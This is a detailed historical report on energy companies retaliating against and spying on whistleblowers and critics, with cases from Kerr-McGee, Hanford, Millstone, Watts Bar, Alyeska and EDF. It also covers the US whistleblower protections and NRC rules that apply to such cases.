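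Federal investigators confirmed at least part of 20 of the union's 39 complaints about working conditions and found three violations of the plant's licence or safety rules. Kerr-McGee had used plutonium metal without permission, had exceeded the safe limit for plutonium in a sealed work box, and had not reported a spill within 24 hours. An analyst also admitted retouching photographs of test welds with a felt-tip pen, though he said he was hiding darkroom flaws. A government task force later concluded that the fuel rods met the required standard.

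The source of Silkwood's contamination remains unknown. Investigators concluded that someone had added plutonium to two of her urine or faecal samples, and that her contamination probably did not come from an accident at the plant. Kerr-McGee claimed that she had taken the plutonium home and contaminated herself, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1984). Her estate sued, and a jury awarded it $10.5 million. An appeals court overturned the award, but in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated most of it, while letting the company challenge the amount. The two sides settled in 1986 for $1.38 million. Neither the investigation nor the lawsuit decided whether Kerr-McGee had retaliated against anyone.

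Most of the evidence of retaliation comes from a letter the union sent the NRC in January 1975. In it, the union accused Kerr-McGee of using polygraph tests to find out which employees were talking to the union and to NRC investigators. The union said the company then moved several employees to an isolated warehouse, where a supervisor had to stay with them at all times. It also said the company later fired one of them, a former union committeeman, and sent the chairman of the local union to the dirtiest part of the plant.

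Kerr-McGee did have a security incident to investigate. On 16 December 1974 its staff found uranium pellets on the ground outside a building, and an NRC inspector suspected that someone had thrown out a few handfuls to embarrass the managers. A company could reasonably question people about missing nuclear material, but asking them whether they had spoken to a regulator would be an attempt to catch whistleblowers. When GAO reported, no agency had determined which of these Kerr-McGee had done. The National Labor Relations Board had stopped its inquiry to avoid interfering with the FBI, while the Justice Department was still considering whether the FBI should investigate harassment.

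Some NRC staff suspected the complainants' motives too. They listed events suggesting that the union had timed its allegations to help it survive a vote on whether to keep it, which it won 88 to 61. The union had not raised any of the complaints at its monthly safety meetings with the company. The staff may well have been right about the union's motives, but about half of the complaints had some substance.

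Silkwood's estate also claimed that Kerr-McGee managers had tapped telephones, broken into private homes and kept dossiers on union organisers. The managers denied this. Theis (1978), in *Silkwood Ex Rel. Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp*, dismissed the claims without deciding whether they were true. The estate had relied on an 1871 civil rights law that applied only to acts motivated by hostility towards a group such as a race or religion, and he ruled that workers who organised a union or filed safety complaints were not such a group.

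### Ed Bricker at Hanford

Congress passed the first whistleblower law for nuclear workers in 1978, but the law did not cover the private contractors that ran the government's nuclear weapons plants. Ed Bricker worked for one of these contractors, Rockwell, at the Hanford site in Washington State, which made plutonium for the Energy Department. He complained that blueprints at the plutonium plant did not show new pipes and valves, so a worker might send plutonium the wrong way and set off a chain reaction. He also objected to unqualified operators in the control room and to windows so stained that workers could barely see the plutonium they were handling.

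The Seattle Times' *The Plot To Get Ed Bricker* (1990) uses company memos and a Labor Department investigation to describe what happened next. In March 1986 Bricker secretly contacted a congressional investigator and left a phone message with a safety complaint for the Energy Department's manager at Hanford. The manager should have kept the complaint confidential but called the president of Rockwell about it. In October, after Bricker walked out of a meeting, Rockwell ordered him to see a company psychologist or lose his job.

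In January 1987 a friend of Bricker's told a plant manager that Bricker had spoken to a newspaper. The next morning Rockwell's general manager ordered an "action plan" for Bricker's "timely termination". Whitney Walker, a senior security official who had once led the site's armed patrol, named the operation "Special Item - Mole". His men visited the homes of employees who knew Bricker. Rockwell officials asked one worker to pose as a whistleblower and meet Bricker and the reporter, but the worker refused. Others sought Bricker's medical records and encouraged the union to hold an election, in which Bricker lost his post as shop steward.

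Walker insisted that the operation was legitimate because Bricker had broken company rules on contact with the press. A plutonium plant has to trace leaks of weapons secrets, but the managers' memos show that they suspected Bricker of leaking safety information, and that they planned to dismiss him before they had checked whether his complaints were true. Rockwell's public relations staff listed possible responses to his interviews and put investigating his allegations last.

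When Westinghouse took over the site in mid-1987, senior officials ordered an end to the operation because it might violate Bricker's rights. Managers who had stayed on from Rockwell kept tracking him anyway. By March 1989 the company had 11 volumes of information on him, including a note describing a colleague as "a guy who talks to Ed". An investigations manager wrote that the file did not "officially exist in our records system".

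Bricker had asked the Energy Department's inspector general to investigate, but according to a Westinghouse memo, the office's local manager privately told the company that the inspector general's agents were discounting his claims. The Labor Department eventually concluded that Rockwell, and to a lesser degree Westinghouse and the Energy Department, had violated his rights. It found no justification for the psychological examination.

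No whistleblower statute covered Bricker, so the Labor Department had investigated under an internal Energy Department order. He sued for violations of his constitutional rights, but McDonald (1991) dismissed those claims in *Bricker v. Rockwell Hanford Operations, Div. of Rockwell Int'l Corp*. Between 1986 and 1990, members of Congress had introduced several bills to protect workers at the weapons plants, and all had failed. The judge called this "deliberate inaction" and ruled that he could not create a remedy that Congress had declined to create. According to The Spokesman-Review, Bricker's case could have settled for $60,000 in 1990. The legal bill later passed $1 million before a trial had been scheduled, and taxpayers were covering the contractors' costs.

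*Inspection of Surveillance Equipment and Activities at DOE Field Office, Richland* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 1991) reported that the Hanford site had listed 37 listening devices, some designed for eavesdropping, which the department had banned its contractors from buying. Officials identified 14 cases of covert video surveillance. Most concerned theft, none involved sound, and two used cameras in men's changing rooms. Neither the department nor the site had any guidelines on when investigators could watch people secretly.

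The Energy Secretary, James Watkins, wrote that the inspection had found no evidence of misuse, but he still had the equipment removed from the sites. His reassurance is weaker than it seems because the list of cases came from the security offices' own files, and the offices produced four of the 14 only after the inspectors' first visit. In Bricker's case, Westinghouse had already kept a large file outside its official records.

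### Access checks, clearances and psychologists

Rockwell could send Bricker to a psychologist without a secret operation, because nuclear companies have to judge whether their staff are reliable. The procedures for doing so are legal, routine and often wise.

To work without an escort in the protected area of a commercial reactor, an employee needs access authorisation. The company checks her identity, employment record, finances and criminal history, and a psychologist assesses her. She is then subject to behavioural observation, which requires colleagues and supervisors to report signs that she may be unfit or dangerous, such as drunkenness or a sudden change in mood. Losing access usually means losing the job, and because reactor operators share access records, it can also make it harder for her to work at other plants.

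An angry employee who has fallen out with her colleagues and keeps talking about a grievance may become a saboteur, but she may equally be an engineer whose managers have ignored her safety complaints for two years. Retaliation can also produce the signs that the observers look for. After Rockwell began its campaign against Bricker, doctors found that he had a skin ailment caused by stress and told him not to work with chemicals. His colleagues thought he was getting special treatment and isolated him further.

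Bricker was not the only one. In August 1989 the New York Times described four nuclear workers whose employers had sent them to psychologists after they complained. The article, which Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2009) reposted, also reported that a psychologist thought the referral system was open to abuse.

Inez Austin, a senior engineer at Hanford's tank farms, had a similar experience. In June 1990 her boss gave her three days to write a report on the safety of pumping liquid out of five waste tanks, according to The Seattle Times' *Hanford Whistle Blower Breaking the Code* (1990). Workers in the 1950s had put ferrocyanide, a compound that can explode in some conditions, into 22 of the site's tanks. Austin refused to approve the work. Westinghouse ordered her to have a psychological evaluation, and she said managers had tried to take away her security clearance.

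Sivula (1990) reported in the Tri-City Herald that the company's president denied anyone had targeted Austin's clearance. Under a settlement, Austin got a new job, a new performance evaluation and a month's paid leave. In return, she agreed not to take part in any legal action against Westinghouse and withdrew her request for a Labor Department investigation. As a result, no investigator decided whether her original evaluation was retaliation.

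Security clearance decisions are hard to challenge. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an outside board could not review the Navy's reasons for refusing a clearance, and courts have since dismissed many suits that would have required them to review such reasons. Workers at commercial reactors have somewhat better protection. Under NRC rules, a company that denies someone access must tell them why, let them respond and give them an impartial review, although the reviewers can be the company's own managers.

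### Section 211 and the NRC's rule

In 1992 Congress extended the whistleblower law to contractors at the weapons plants and renumbered it as section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. It also gave workers 180 days to file a complaint, up from 30. The law protects an employee who does any of the following:

- tells her employer about a suspected violation of the nuclear safety laws
- refuses to take part in an illegal practice, after telling the employer that it is illegal
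- testifies to Congress or in an official proceeding about those laws
- starts or assists a proceeding to enforce them

It does not protect someone who deliberately causes a violation without the employer's direction. Journalists are not on the list, although the Labor Department has sometimes protected workers who spoke to the press.

A worker complains to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. Its investigators can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages, damages and legal costs. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, and can appeal the judge's decision to a review board and then to a federal appeals court. Since 2005, a worker who has waited a year without a final decision has been able to start again in a federal trial court.

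The burden of proof is the most useful part of the law for workers. The employee only has to show that her safety complaint contributed to the company's decision against her, even if the company had other reasons. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the complaint. An accurate but minor charge of mishandling documents would not meet that standard if colleagues who had done the same thing, but had never complained, kept their jobs. California's 2025 AI law has a similar rule.

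Workers have won under this law. In 2014 OSHA ordered a Hanford contractor to reinstate an environmental specialist and pay more than $220,000, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Hanford nuclear facility contractor to reinstate worker*. Walter Tamosaitis, a research manager, raised doubts about the safety of a waste treatment plant being built at Hanford, and shortly afterward, in July 2010, his company removed him from the project. His lawyer said the company then gave him no meaningful work for 15 months. It laid him off in 2013. He settled for $4.1 million in August 2015, five years after his removal and almost a year before his trial was due, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015).

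The NRC's own rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids reactor operators and their contractors from discriminating against employees for raising safety concerns. The agency can fine a company that breaks the rule, or suspend or revoke its licence. It cannot order the company to reinstate an employee, which is the Labor Department's job, so one act of retaliation can lead to two separate investigations.

NRC lawyers advised staff to look at four elements: whether the employee raised a safety concern, whether the employer knew about it, whether the employer then took action against her, and whether it did so because of the concern. Under the guidance, which the NRC published with a review of three cases, an employee can meet the first element by writing a concern down or mentioning it inside the company, without going to a regulator.

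The rule also bars companies from using an employment or settlement agreement to stop someone from taking safety information to the NRC. Austin's agreement with Westinghouse was made at a site the NRC did not regulate. At a commercial reactor, neither a settlement nor an exit agreement like OpenAI's could lawfully have kept an engineer from going to the NRC.

### George Galatis and Millstone

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone in Connecticut. Section 211 and the NRC's rule both applied there but did not prevent years of retaliation.

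George Galatis, a senior engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant, learned in 1992 that the plant routinely moved all of Unit 1's fuel into a cooling pool during refuelling, although its safety analysis assumed that it would normally move only about a third. He feared that the pool could overheat if its cooling failed. Dissatisfied with his managers' response, he petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in August 1995. The NRC's inspector general later found that NRC staff had known about the practice for years without stopping it. Time magazine put Galatis on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were shut down.

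His petition does not fully explain the shutdown. Inspectors had found more widespread problems, including equipment and procedures that did not match the plants' design documents. An investigation report that the NRC released, with the employee's name blacked out, gives an idea of what complaining at Millstone was like. The employee told a manager that he was dissatisfied with the company's answers on spent fuel and might take "definitive action, possibly with the NRC". He later took his concerns to the company's safety concerns programme and the NRC.

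The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) summarised the agency's review of the previous ten years at Millstone. Employees had brought the NRC an average of 42 allegations a year, which the reviewers took as a sign that the company's own programme did not work. Employees also believed that managers who discriminated against them had not been properly disciplined. The company's internal studies had reached much the same conclusions since 1991, including that managers "tended to punish rather than reward" people who raised concerns. The company kept commissioning studies but did not carry out their recommendations.

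The NRC had also cited the company for violations and taken tougher enforcement action, without lasting effect. On 24 October 1996 it went further and barred the company from restarting any Millstone reactor until it had drawn up a plan to resolve its employees' safety concerns and protect them from retaliation. The company also had to hire an independent organisation, approved by the NRC, whose staff had never worked on the matters they would oversee.

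The overseers had unrestricted access to the site. They surveyed employees and audited the company's investigations into harassment. At least every quarter, they reported to the NRC and the company at the same time, so that the company could not edit the findings first. Employees who would not take a concern to the company or the NRC could take it to the overseers, who had to pass it to the NRC and keep the employee's name from anyone who did not need it. The overseers could not withhold the name from the NRC, which may have discouraged some people from coming forward.

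The restart condition gave the order much of its force, because a company with three idle reactors has to buy electricity elsewhere while still paying its staff. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never did. In January 1999 Travers, the NRC's senior staff official, recommended ending the oversight (*Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, 1999). Commissioner Merrifield agreed because the evidence showed improvement and the company planned to keep paying for independent audits (NRC voting record, 1999).

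### The 1996 policy and employee concerns programmes

In May 1996, while the Millstone reactors were shut down, the NRC published a policy statement on nuclear workers' freedom to raise concerns. It aimed for what the NRC calls a "safety-conscious work environment," where staff raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC expects employees to feel free to go to either their managers or the NRC, and it expects the company to review each concern promptly, prioritize it by its importance for safety, and tell the employee what it decided.

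The policy goes much further than section 211. A company that never retaliates against anyone complies with the statute, even if nobody in its control room dares to question a manager. The policy covers that silence too, but it is not binding, so the NRC cannot fine a company simply because its staff are afraid to speak up.

The policy also suggests a holding period for disputed dismissals. An employer that believes it had good reason to act against an employee can maintain her pay and benefits while it reviews the case again or waits for the Labor Department to rule. This costs a large company little, and the employee can still pay her mortgage during a long dispute.

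Most nuclear plants have an employee concerns programme, an office outside the normal chain of command that receives complaints, investigates them and reports back. The NRC encourages these programmes but does not generally require them. They suit an employee who distrusts her supervisor but not the whole company, and they can often fix a problem sooner than a federal inspector. Their weakness is that the company pays for them and decides how much power they have. Millstone had such a programme throughout the years its managers were punishing people, and the company's study team concluded in January 1996 that a lack of support from executives had always undermined it.

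### Watts Bar: from a complaint to an order

When the NRC finds signs that employees are afraid to speak, it can send the company a chilling effect letter. In it, the NRC sets out the evidence and asks the company to explain what it will do, but does not impose a fine. The letter is public, so journalists, investors and the plant's own staff can read it. According to an NRC statement reposted by Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2016), the purpose is to make sure that companies encourage workers to raise concerns and that managers deal with those concerns promptly.

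The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, received one about its Watts Bar plant. The NRC had begun reviewing the plant's working environment in 2015. On 4 January 2016 someone complained through the hotline of TVA's inspector general, whose office did not answer to the plant's managers. The complaint was about a chilled and hostile environment in the operations department, whose staff run the reactors. The inspector general investigated and passed information to the NRC, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *NTD Consulting Group, LLC's Assessment of Tennessee Valley Authority's Evaluation* (2017).

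The NRC sent its letter on 23 March, eleven weeks after the complaint. It concluded that operators believed they could not raise concerns through every available channel without retaliation. It was also concerned that some licensed operators "may have been unduly influenced and directed" by people outside the control room (NRC, 2016). Federal rules make licensed operators responsible for the reactor's controls, so a manager who pressures them weakens a safeguard as well as frightening staff.

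The NRC had not found any serious safety violations at that point, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Sets Nov. 2 Meeting on Watts Bar Work Environment* (2017). It sent the letter as an early warning, without waiting for an accident to prove the operators right.

TVA responded formally in April 2016, and NRC inspectors returned that September. TVA also evaluated its own workplace, and its inspector general hired a consultant to check the evaluation. The resulting report came out in April 2017. Lochbaum (2017), in *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, concluded from it that TVA had still not restored a proper safety culture nearly 13 months after the letter. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the NRC, but he had followed similar problems at Millstone and two other sites. At Sequoyah, another TVA plant, operators generally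 told interviewers that they felt free to speak, so the fear at Watts Bar was probably not just normal for nuclear work.

In June 2017 TVA and the NRC went to mediation. The NRC then issued a confirmatory order that legally bound TVA to the long list of changes it had agreed to make. The two were still discussing progress at a public meeting in October 2018, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*.

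In 2020 the NRC proposed fining TVA more than $900,000 over the November 2015 start-up of a Watts Bar reactor and inaccurate information TVA had given inspectors about it. By then the operators' complaints looked much more serious than they had in the spring of 2016.

### Slow enforcement and the regulator's reply

At Watts Bar, the NRC acted on the hotline complaint within weeks, but it took well over a year to move from a letter to a binding order and almost five years to propose the fine. An operator who complained in 2015 might have changed jobs or retired before seeing any penalty.

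Critics have made similar complaints since the Millstone case. In 1996 a Connecticut state advisory council listed among its concerns that both Northeast Utilities and the NRC had failed to respond to nuclear employees promptly and appropriately. The NRC had opened a review in December 1995 of how both it and the company had handled the employees' allegations. When it ordered outside oversight, it conceded that its earlier enforcement had not worked.

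The regulator also argued that changing a workplace takes time. It planned to reconsider the Millstone oversight 12 to 24 months after the company started carrying out its plan, and closed the order a little over two years after issuing it. That seems a realistic pace for rebuilding trust, but did nothing for the people who had already lost their jobs or given up complaining.

The number of allegations at a plant is hard to interpret. Millstone's 42 a year might mean that the plant was unusually dangerous or that its managers were unusually bad at listening, but they also mean that many employees trusted the NRC enough to contact it. A plant with no allegations may have satisfied staff, or staff who are afraid to complain. The proportion of complaints that investigators uphold is almost as hard to interpret, because proving why a manager acted is far harder than proving that a pump failed.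 At Kerr-McGee, inspectors spent about two weeks checking the union's complaints about working conditions, while the union's harassment complaint passed between three agencies.

NRC staff proposed a binding rule on safety-conscious work environments, which would have made the agency's 1996 policy enforceable, but in 2003 the commissioners rejected the rule and asked for guidance instead. It would have been awkward to apply, since a company could obey every procedure and still have frightened employees. Without a rule, the NRC can fine a company for punishing a particular person, but if nobody speaks up and so nobody is punished, it has to rely on letters, inspections and the company's willingness to sign an agreement.

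## Energy companies that spied on critics: Alyeska and EDF

At Hanford, Rockwell's own security staff pursued the man who was talking to reporters. In 1990 Alyeska, which runs the trans-Alaska oil pipeline, hired private detectives for a similar job. In 2006 a consultancy under contract to EDF, which runs France's nuclear plants, hacked a Greenpeace campaigner's computer. Alyeska and EDF both had something real to protect, but using outsiders made it harder to establish who had ordered what.

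### Charles Hamel and his sources

Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, a consortium of seven oil companies including Exxon, BP and Atlantic Richfield, operates the 800-mile pipeline. Charles Hamel, an oil broker, lost his clients in the early 1980s after they found that the Alaskan oil they were buying was heavily diluted with water. He blamed Exxon and the pipeline's other owners and complained to the Alaska Public Utilities Commission. Erlene Blake, a former Alyeska laboratory technician, testified to the commission that her supervisors had ordered her to falsify test results, but she could not produce the notebooks where she had recorded the true figures. According to Hamel, another employee, Bob Scott, later told him that two supervisors had boasted of taking the notebooks from her locker.

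Scott and others began giving Hamel information about pollution and worker safety, which he passed to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Congress and reporters. Hamel's information led the EPA to propose a $20,000 fine in 1991 for illegal waste-water dumping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alyeska Faces Fresh Allegations of Spying on Whistle-Blowers*.

Hamel also wanted money. He was suing Exxon, and when the industry asked in 1985 what it would take to end the dispute, he put his losses at $12 million. He also asked for an independent pollution monitoring programme and a medical fund for exposed workers. The oil companies portrayed him as an extortionist with a grudge.

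Alyeska had already sued the EPA for the documents Hamel gave the government. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's refusal to release them, because doing so could have exposed his sources to retaliation. The following March the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil into Prince William Sound. The House Interior Committee began investigating, and Hamel became one of its most important informants.

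### The Ecolit Group

Alyeska hired Wackenhut, a Florida security firm that had guarded the pipeline since 1977. Wayne Black, who led Wackenhut's special investigations division in Miami, ran the operation as Case 427.

In March 1990 Black sent a trainee, Ricki Jacobson, to an environmental conference in Anchorage with a false driving licence. She posed as a researcher for a fictitious group called Ecolit, short for "ecological litigation". Black told her not to keep the activity logs that Wackenhut usually required. He pointed Hamel out to her at the hotel, and she later watched Hamel in the bar. She then took the same flight out of Alaska as Hamel, which she said was a coincidence, and he invited her to sit with him. He told her that he had sources inside Alyeska. In sworn statements, other former employees described a plan to befriend Hamel and "compromise him" in some way.

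Black, calling himself Dr Wayne Jenkins, phoned Hamel from Miami and recorded at least one of the calls. On 9 May he and Jacobson visited Hamel's home in Virginia, where she saw Black leafing through Hamel's mail and papers whenever Hamel left the room. On the flight home Black pulled out two envelopes he had taken. When Jacobson objected, he answered that "they were stolen anyway". She had already told him in writing that she wanted no more contact with Hamel, and she resigned in June.

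In August Black opened an Ecolit office in Arlington, Virginia, and staffed it with Sherree Rich, a former police officer with undercover experience. Rich put up "Save the Whales" posters and took daily calls from a fake Miami branch. Rick Lund, another investigator, rented a room down the corridor under a false name. He ran wires between the two offices by pulling them through the space above the ceiling with a remote-controlled toy dune buggy. A video camera hidden in a portable stereo then recorded Hamel's meetings with Black.

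Hamel was nearly broke and worn out. Ecolit promised legal help for the employees who had confided in him, and Rich gave him two cheques, one of them for $2,000. In a note to his lawyer, Hamel called it "the stuff that dreams are made of". He later testified that he had been so eager to interest Black that he compromised many of his sources.

Besides getting information from Hamel directly, the investigators searched his rubbish and obtained his telephone and credit records, and Rich used a computer to scan the documents he handed over. The telephone records probably did the most harm to other people, because they listed the number of everyone he had called, whether or not that person had given him a document.

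### Who ordered the operation and who stopped it

J. P. Wellington, Alyeska's head of corporate security, spoke to Black about the case at least twice a week and knew all its details, according to Black. That makes it unlikely that Wackenhut exceeded its instructions without Alyeska knowing. In 1991 Alyeska's president, James Hermiller, told employees in a memo that neither company had done anything illegal.

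The people who carried out the deception knew much less. Jacobson had only a case number and still did not know the client's name when she went to Hamel's home. Rich assumed Exxon was behind the investigation because her superiors used "Exxon" and "Alyeska" interchangeably. An employee who doesn't know the client or the purpose of a job cannot easily judge whether it is legitimate or warn anyone at the client company.

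Representatives of Exxon, BP and Atlantic Richfield testified that they ordered an end to the operation as soon as they learned its details at a September 1990 meeting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Alyeska Spyjinks Probe Has Surprise End* (1991), they were especially worried when they heard George Miller's name. Miller, a California Democrat, chaired the House Interior Committee. Rich heard that Alyeska's lawyers wanted the operation stopped, and she believed one concern was that Wackenhut was confirming Hamel's information about environmental wrongdoing and had no way to handle it. Both explanations may be true. The owners deserve some credit for ending the operation, but Hamel learned of it only because former Wackenhut employees came forward.

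### The inquiry in Congress

Miller's committee asked both companies for their records in August 1991 and held hearings that November. In his opening remarks, *Statement of the Honorable George Miller* (1991), Miller said the committee wanted to know whether Alyeska had tried to disrupt a source of information for Congress. He said it would not judge Hamel's business disputes or environmental allegations.

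Rich may have had a grievance against Wackenhut, which in January 1991 had made her choose between resigning and being fired after a dispute about collecting rubbish for another case. But the committee did not depend on her word, because it had obtained recordings and company documents. It used some of these despite objections that they were confidential legal communications.

Notes of a May 1990 meeting between Black and William Richey, Wackenhut's outside lawyer, included a "menu" of possible actions, with the benefits and drawbacks of "going after Miller". The best goal, according to the notes, was "getting Miller and Hamel indicted for encouraging theft of property". Wackenhut's officials and lawyers denied that Miller or his staff had ever been targets. The notes prove only that the two men discussed the idea, but they also include a statement that the investigation had reached the stage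 where it needed to pursue an allegation against the congressman.

Miller was not a neutral investigator, because he was investigating a plan to have him indicted. Republicans on the committee asked whether it had accepted stolen documents, and Miller said that, to his knowledge, it had not. On the last day the committee decided not to question Hamel, although he had given prepared testimony. Alyeska's spokeswoman reasonably complained that nobody had asked him about the company's confidential legal papers.

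The House Interior Committee's final report, *Alyeska Pipeline Service Company covert operation* (1992), fills four volumes and includes 44 exhibits from the Republican minority. The committee alleged that Alyeska had committed crimes and sent the report to federal prosecutors on 4 November 1992, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pall of Mistrust Remains 3 Years After Alaska Spill*. No prosecution appears to have followed.

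Some of the investigators became whistleblowers themselves. David Ramirez, who still worked for Wackenhut, gave the committee written testimony and then complained that Black was ruining his reputation. Another investigator resigned over what he called "questionable investigative practices". Black left on 14 November, the day their letters reached a member of Wackenhut's board. The board member said the chairman had told Black to resign or be fired. Black denied this and denied trying to discredit witnesses (Los Angeles Times, *Chief Alyeska Pipeline Investigator Quits*, 1991).

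### The stolen-documents defence

Alyeska said it was trying to find out who had stolen its documents, including confidential communications with its lawyers. This was a legitimate concern, particularly because the documents may have gone to a man who was suing one of its owners. Hamel denied having any stolen documents and described himself as a conduit for information. He also testified that he had received internal Exxon documents about the water in the oil, so the dispute was at least partly about whether copying evidence of an employer's wrongdoing counts as theft.

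Alyeska's methods were poorly suited to its defence that it was trying to recover its property. It could lawfully have demanded the documents, sued for them or called the police, and it did later sue Hamel for them. Scanning the papers Hamel handed over did not recover them, although it could help to show who had supplied them. Rich understood that the purpose was to identify Hamel's sources so that Alyeska could "handle the leaks", and she expected it to dismiss anyone it identified. The courts had refused to let Alyeska obtain the sources' identities from the EPA.

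Some of the methods were also probably illegal. Federal and Virginia law generally let people secretly record conversations they take part in, so Black could film his own meetings with Hamel. But Florida, where he taped at least one phone call, requires everyone on the line to consent. Taking someone's mail is also a crime, whatever it contains.

The choice of targets also weakens the defence. Hamel had never worked for Alyeska and had not promised to keep its secrets. Another target was Dan Lawn, a state environmental inspector and the first regulator to reach the Exxon Valdez, according to *Assessment of Risks and Safety Culture at Alyeska's Valdez Marine Terminal*, published by PWSRCAC, a citizens' council that watches over the oil industry in Prince William Sound. The assessment's author represented Lawn in a lawsuit over the spying. Council members confronted Hermiller over a report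 that the investigators had also targeted one of them, the tour-boat operator Stan Stephens. Alyeska's spokeswoman denied that Stephens was targeted while he was on the council but was unsure whether he had been earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

At least one employee seems to have lost his job because of the operation. Hamel testified that Alyeska had fired Scott, who then lost his home and retirement benefits. Rich believed that the company had identified and fired an employee while she was working on the case, though she did not name him. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Whistleblower Decisions* lists a complaint that appears to be Scott's and that continued until the mid-1990s.

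Hamel sued Alyeska and Wackenhut, and they settled in December 1993. The agreement also ended Alyeska's claim for its documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil Pipeline Operators Settle With Critic Who Said They Spied on Him* reports that the parties did not disclose the terms. Anthony Turrini, a lawyer for the National Wildlife Federation, regretted that no court had assessed blame. Because of the settlement, no judge decided how far a company may go to recover documents from someone who is passing them to Congress.

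### EDF and the hacking of Greenpeace

EDF had good reason to follow Greenpeace's plans. Greenpeace activists repeatedly tried to get into EDF's nuclear plants to show that security was weak, and guards cannot always tell a protester from a saboteur. EDF was also preparing to build a new type of reactor at Flamanville, in Normandy, and expected more protests.

EDF's spying, like Alyeska's, began with a search for a leak. In 2004 EDF hired Kargus Consultants to find out how a classified defence document had left the company. EDF's security staff suspected that Greenpeace had obtained it. The contract described the work as "strategic monitoring". The details come from Tribunal correctionnel de Nanterre's *Greenpeace et autres / EDF et autres* (2011), the judgment of the criminal court that first tried the case. Thierry Lorho, who ran Kargus, had worked for France's foreign intelligence service.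 His contact at EDF was Pierre-Paul François, a former policeman who worked in the department that protected its reactors.

In 2006 Lorho introduced François to Alain Quiros, a self-taught hacker. Quiros and Lorho said that Quiros explained how he would break into Greenpeace's computers, and that they agreed on a trial run, followed by a kind of subscription if it worked. François denied that they had discussed hacking. Lorho said that François then supplied an email address for Yannick Jadot, Greenpeace France's head of campaigns, and a list of keywords.

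Quiros infected Jadot's computer with a program that recorded his keystrokes and copied his files, and took more than 1,400 documents. At the end of September Lorho gave François a CD with some of them. In November Pascal Durieux, François's superior, signed a new contract under which EDF paid Kargus about €4,660 a month to monitor environmentalists' organisations and methods. Quiros had by then moved to Morocco and refused to continue, so Kargus delivered a compilation of web pages, some of them in Dutch, to justify the payments.

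French police discovered the Greenpeace hacking by accident while investigating an intrusion at the laboratory that had found the cyclist Floyd Landis guilty of doping in the 2006 Tour de France. They traced the intrusion to Quiros, who had kept copies of his stolen files as trophies, including the Greenpeace documents. In February 2009 police found the CD in François's safe, and an expert matched its 171 files to the ones Quiros had taken.

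On 10 November 2011 the Nanterre court convicted everyone involved and fined EDF €1.5 million. It sentenced François to three years with 30 months suspended, Durieux and Lorho to three years with two years suspended, and Quiros to two years with 13 months suspended. It also ordered EDF, François and Durieux to pay Greenpeace €500,000 in damages between them.

EDF argued that it was a victim of Kargus too. Its representative pointed out that the company had banned the use of private intelligence firms in May 2006, and that Durieux had signed the November contract without the required approval. The judges rejected this defence. Durieux could approve contracts only up to €20,000, and this one cost about €50,000 over the year. EDF claimed that the monthly instalments had misled its accounts department, but the judges held that the department could have worked out the annual cost. The court found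 that François and Durieux had been given a largely free hand to protect the reactors and had acted only in EDF's interest.

The appeal court in Versailles overturned the convictions of EDF and Durieux in February 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear spying verdict overturned*. It upheld the conviction of François, an EDF employee who ranked below the head of security, and ordered him to pay Greenpeace €5,000. Under French law, a company is criminally liable only for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. The trial court had treated Durieux as EDF's representative, so his acquittal may have removed the basis for convicting the company.

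### How contractors create distance

On paper, the EDF contract was for the kind of threat monitoring that many companies buy legitimately, including Anthropic, which gets protest alerts from Samdesk. An auditor could not have learned about Quiros from the contract. The delivered work was a better clue, because €50,000 was far too much for untranslated web pages.

EDF could also blame Kargus for going beyond its instructions. It was harder for Alyeska to blame its contractor because Alyeska's security manager had talked to Black so often. But using contractors can also make spying harder to hide, because their employees owe the client little loyalty. Several of them exposed Alyeska. At EDF, Quiros's confession led the police to Lorho and then to François.

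### What the companies changed

Hermiller promised the citizens' council in 1991 that Alyeska would not target the council's members, but this did not protect the company's own employees. In July 1993 former employees and inspectors told Congress that Alyeska had persecuted them for reporting problems, and the company settled with five whistleblowers. That autumn, three years after the operation ended, a study for the Interior Department described a "repressive atmosphere" that stifled critics (Los Angeles Times' *Operators of Alaska Pipeline Draw Fire*). The study also found serious defects in the pipeline, and a congressional investigator found 1,000 violations of the electrical code, so many of the employees' complaints about maintenance had evidently been right.

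The owners then promised Congress to correct the pipeline's management and repair problems, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Alyeska Vows to Correct Pipeline's Problems* (1993). By August 1995 congressional auditors found that safety improvements were under way, according to the summary in LegiStorm's *Trans-Alaska Pipeline* (1995). Employees kept filing retaliation complaints. One ended in a settlement, recorded in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Final Order Approving Settlement and Dismissing Complaint* (1996), and a judge dismissed another in 1997 because the worker had not shown discrimination. Two cases are too few to judge whether employees had become less afraid.

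EDF's experience is better evidence about rules on contractors. Its ban had been in place for six months when Durieux signed the contract with Kargus. Lorho also proved at the trial that he had worked for EDF again in March and October 2008, through another company, CEIS. The Nanterre judges concluded that such a ban achieves little if a go-between can hire the same people through undeclared subcontracting.

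After the police search in 2009, EDF moved François and Durieux to other jobs and reviewed its contracts. According to World Nuclear News' *EDF fined for hacking Greenpeace computers*, EDF found and cancelled another monitoring contract, with a firm called Securewyse, that staff had signed without following the rules. EDF's accounts department could have identified this contract before the criminal investigation.

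## Technology companies that hunted leakers and critics: Hewlett-Packard and eBay

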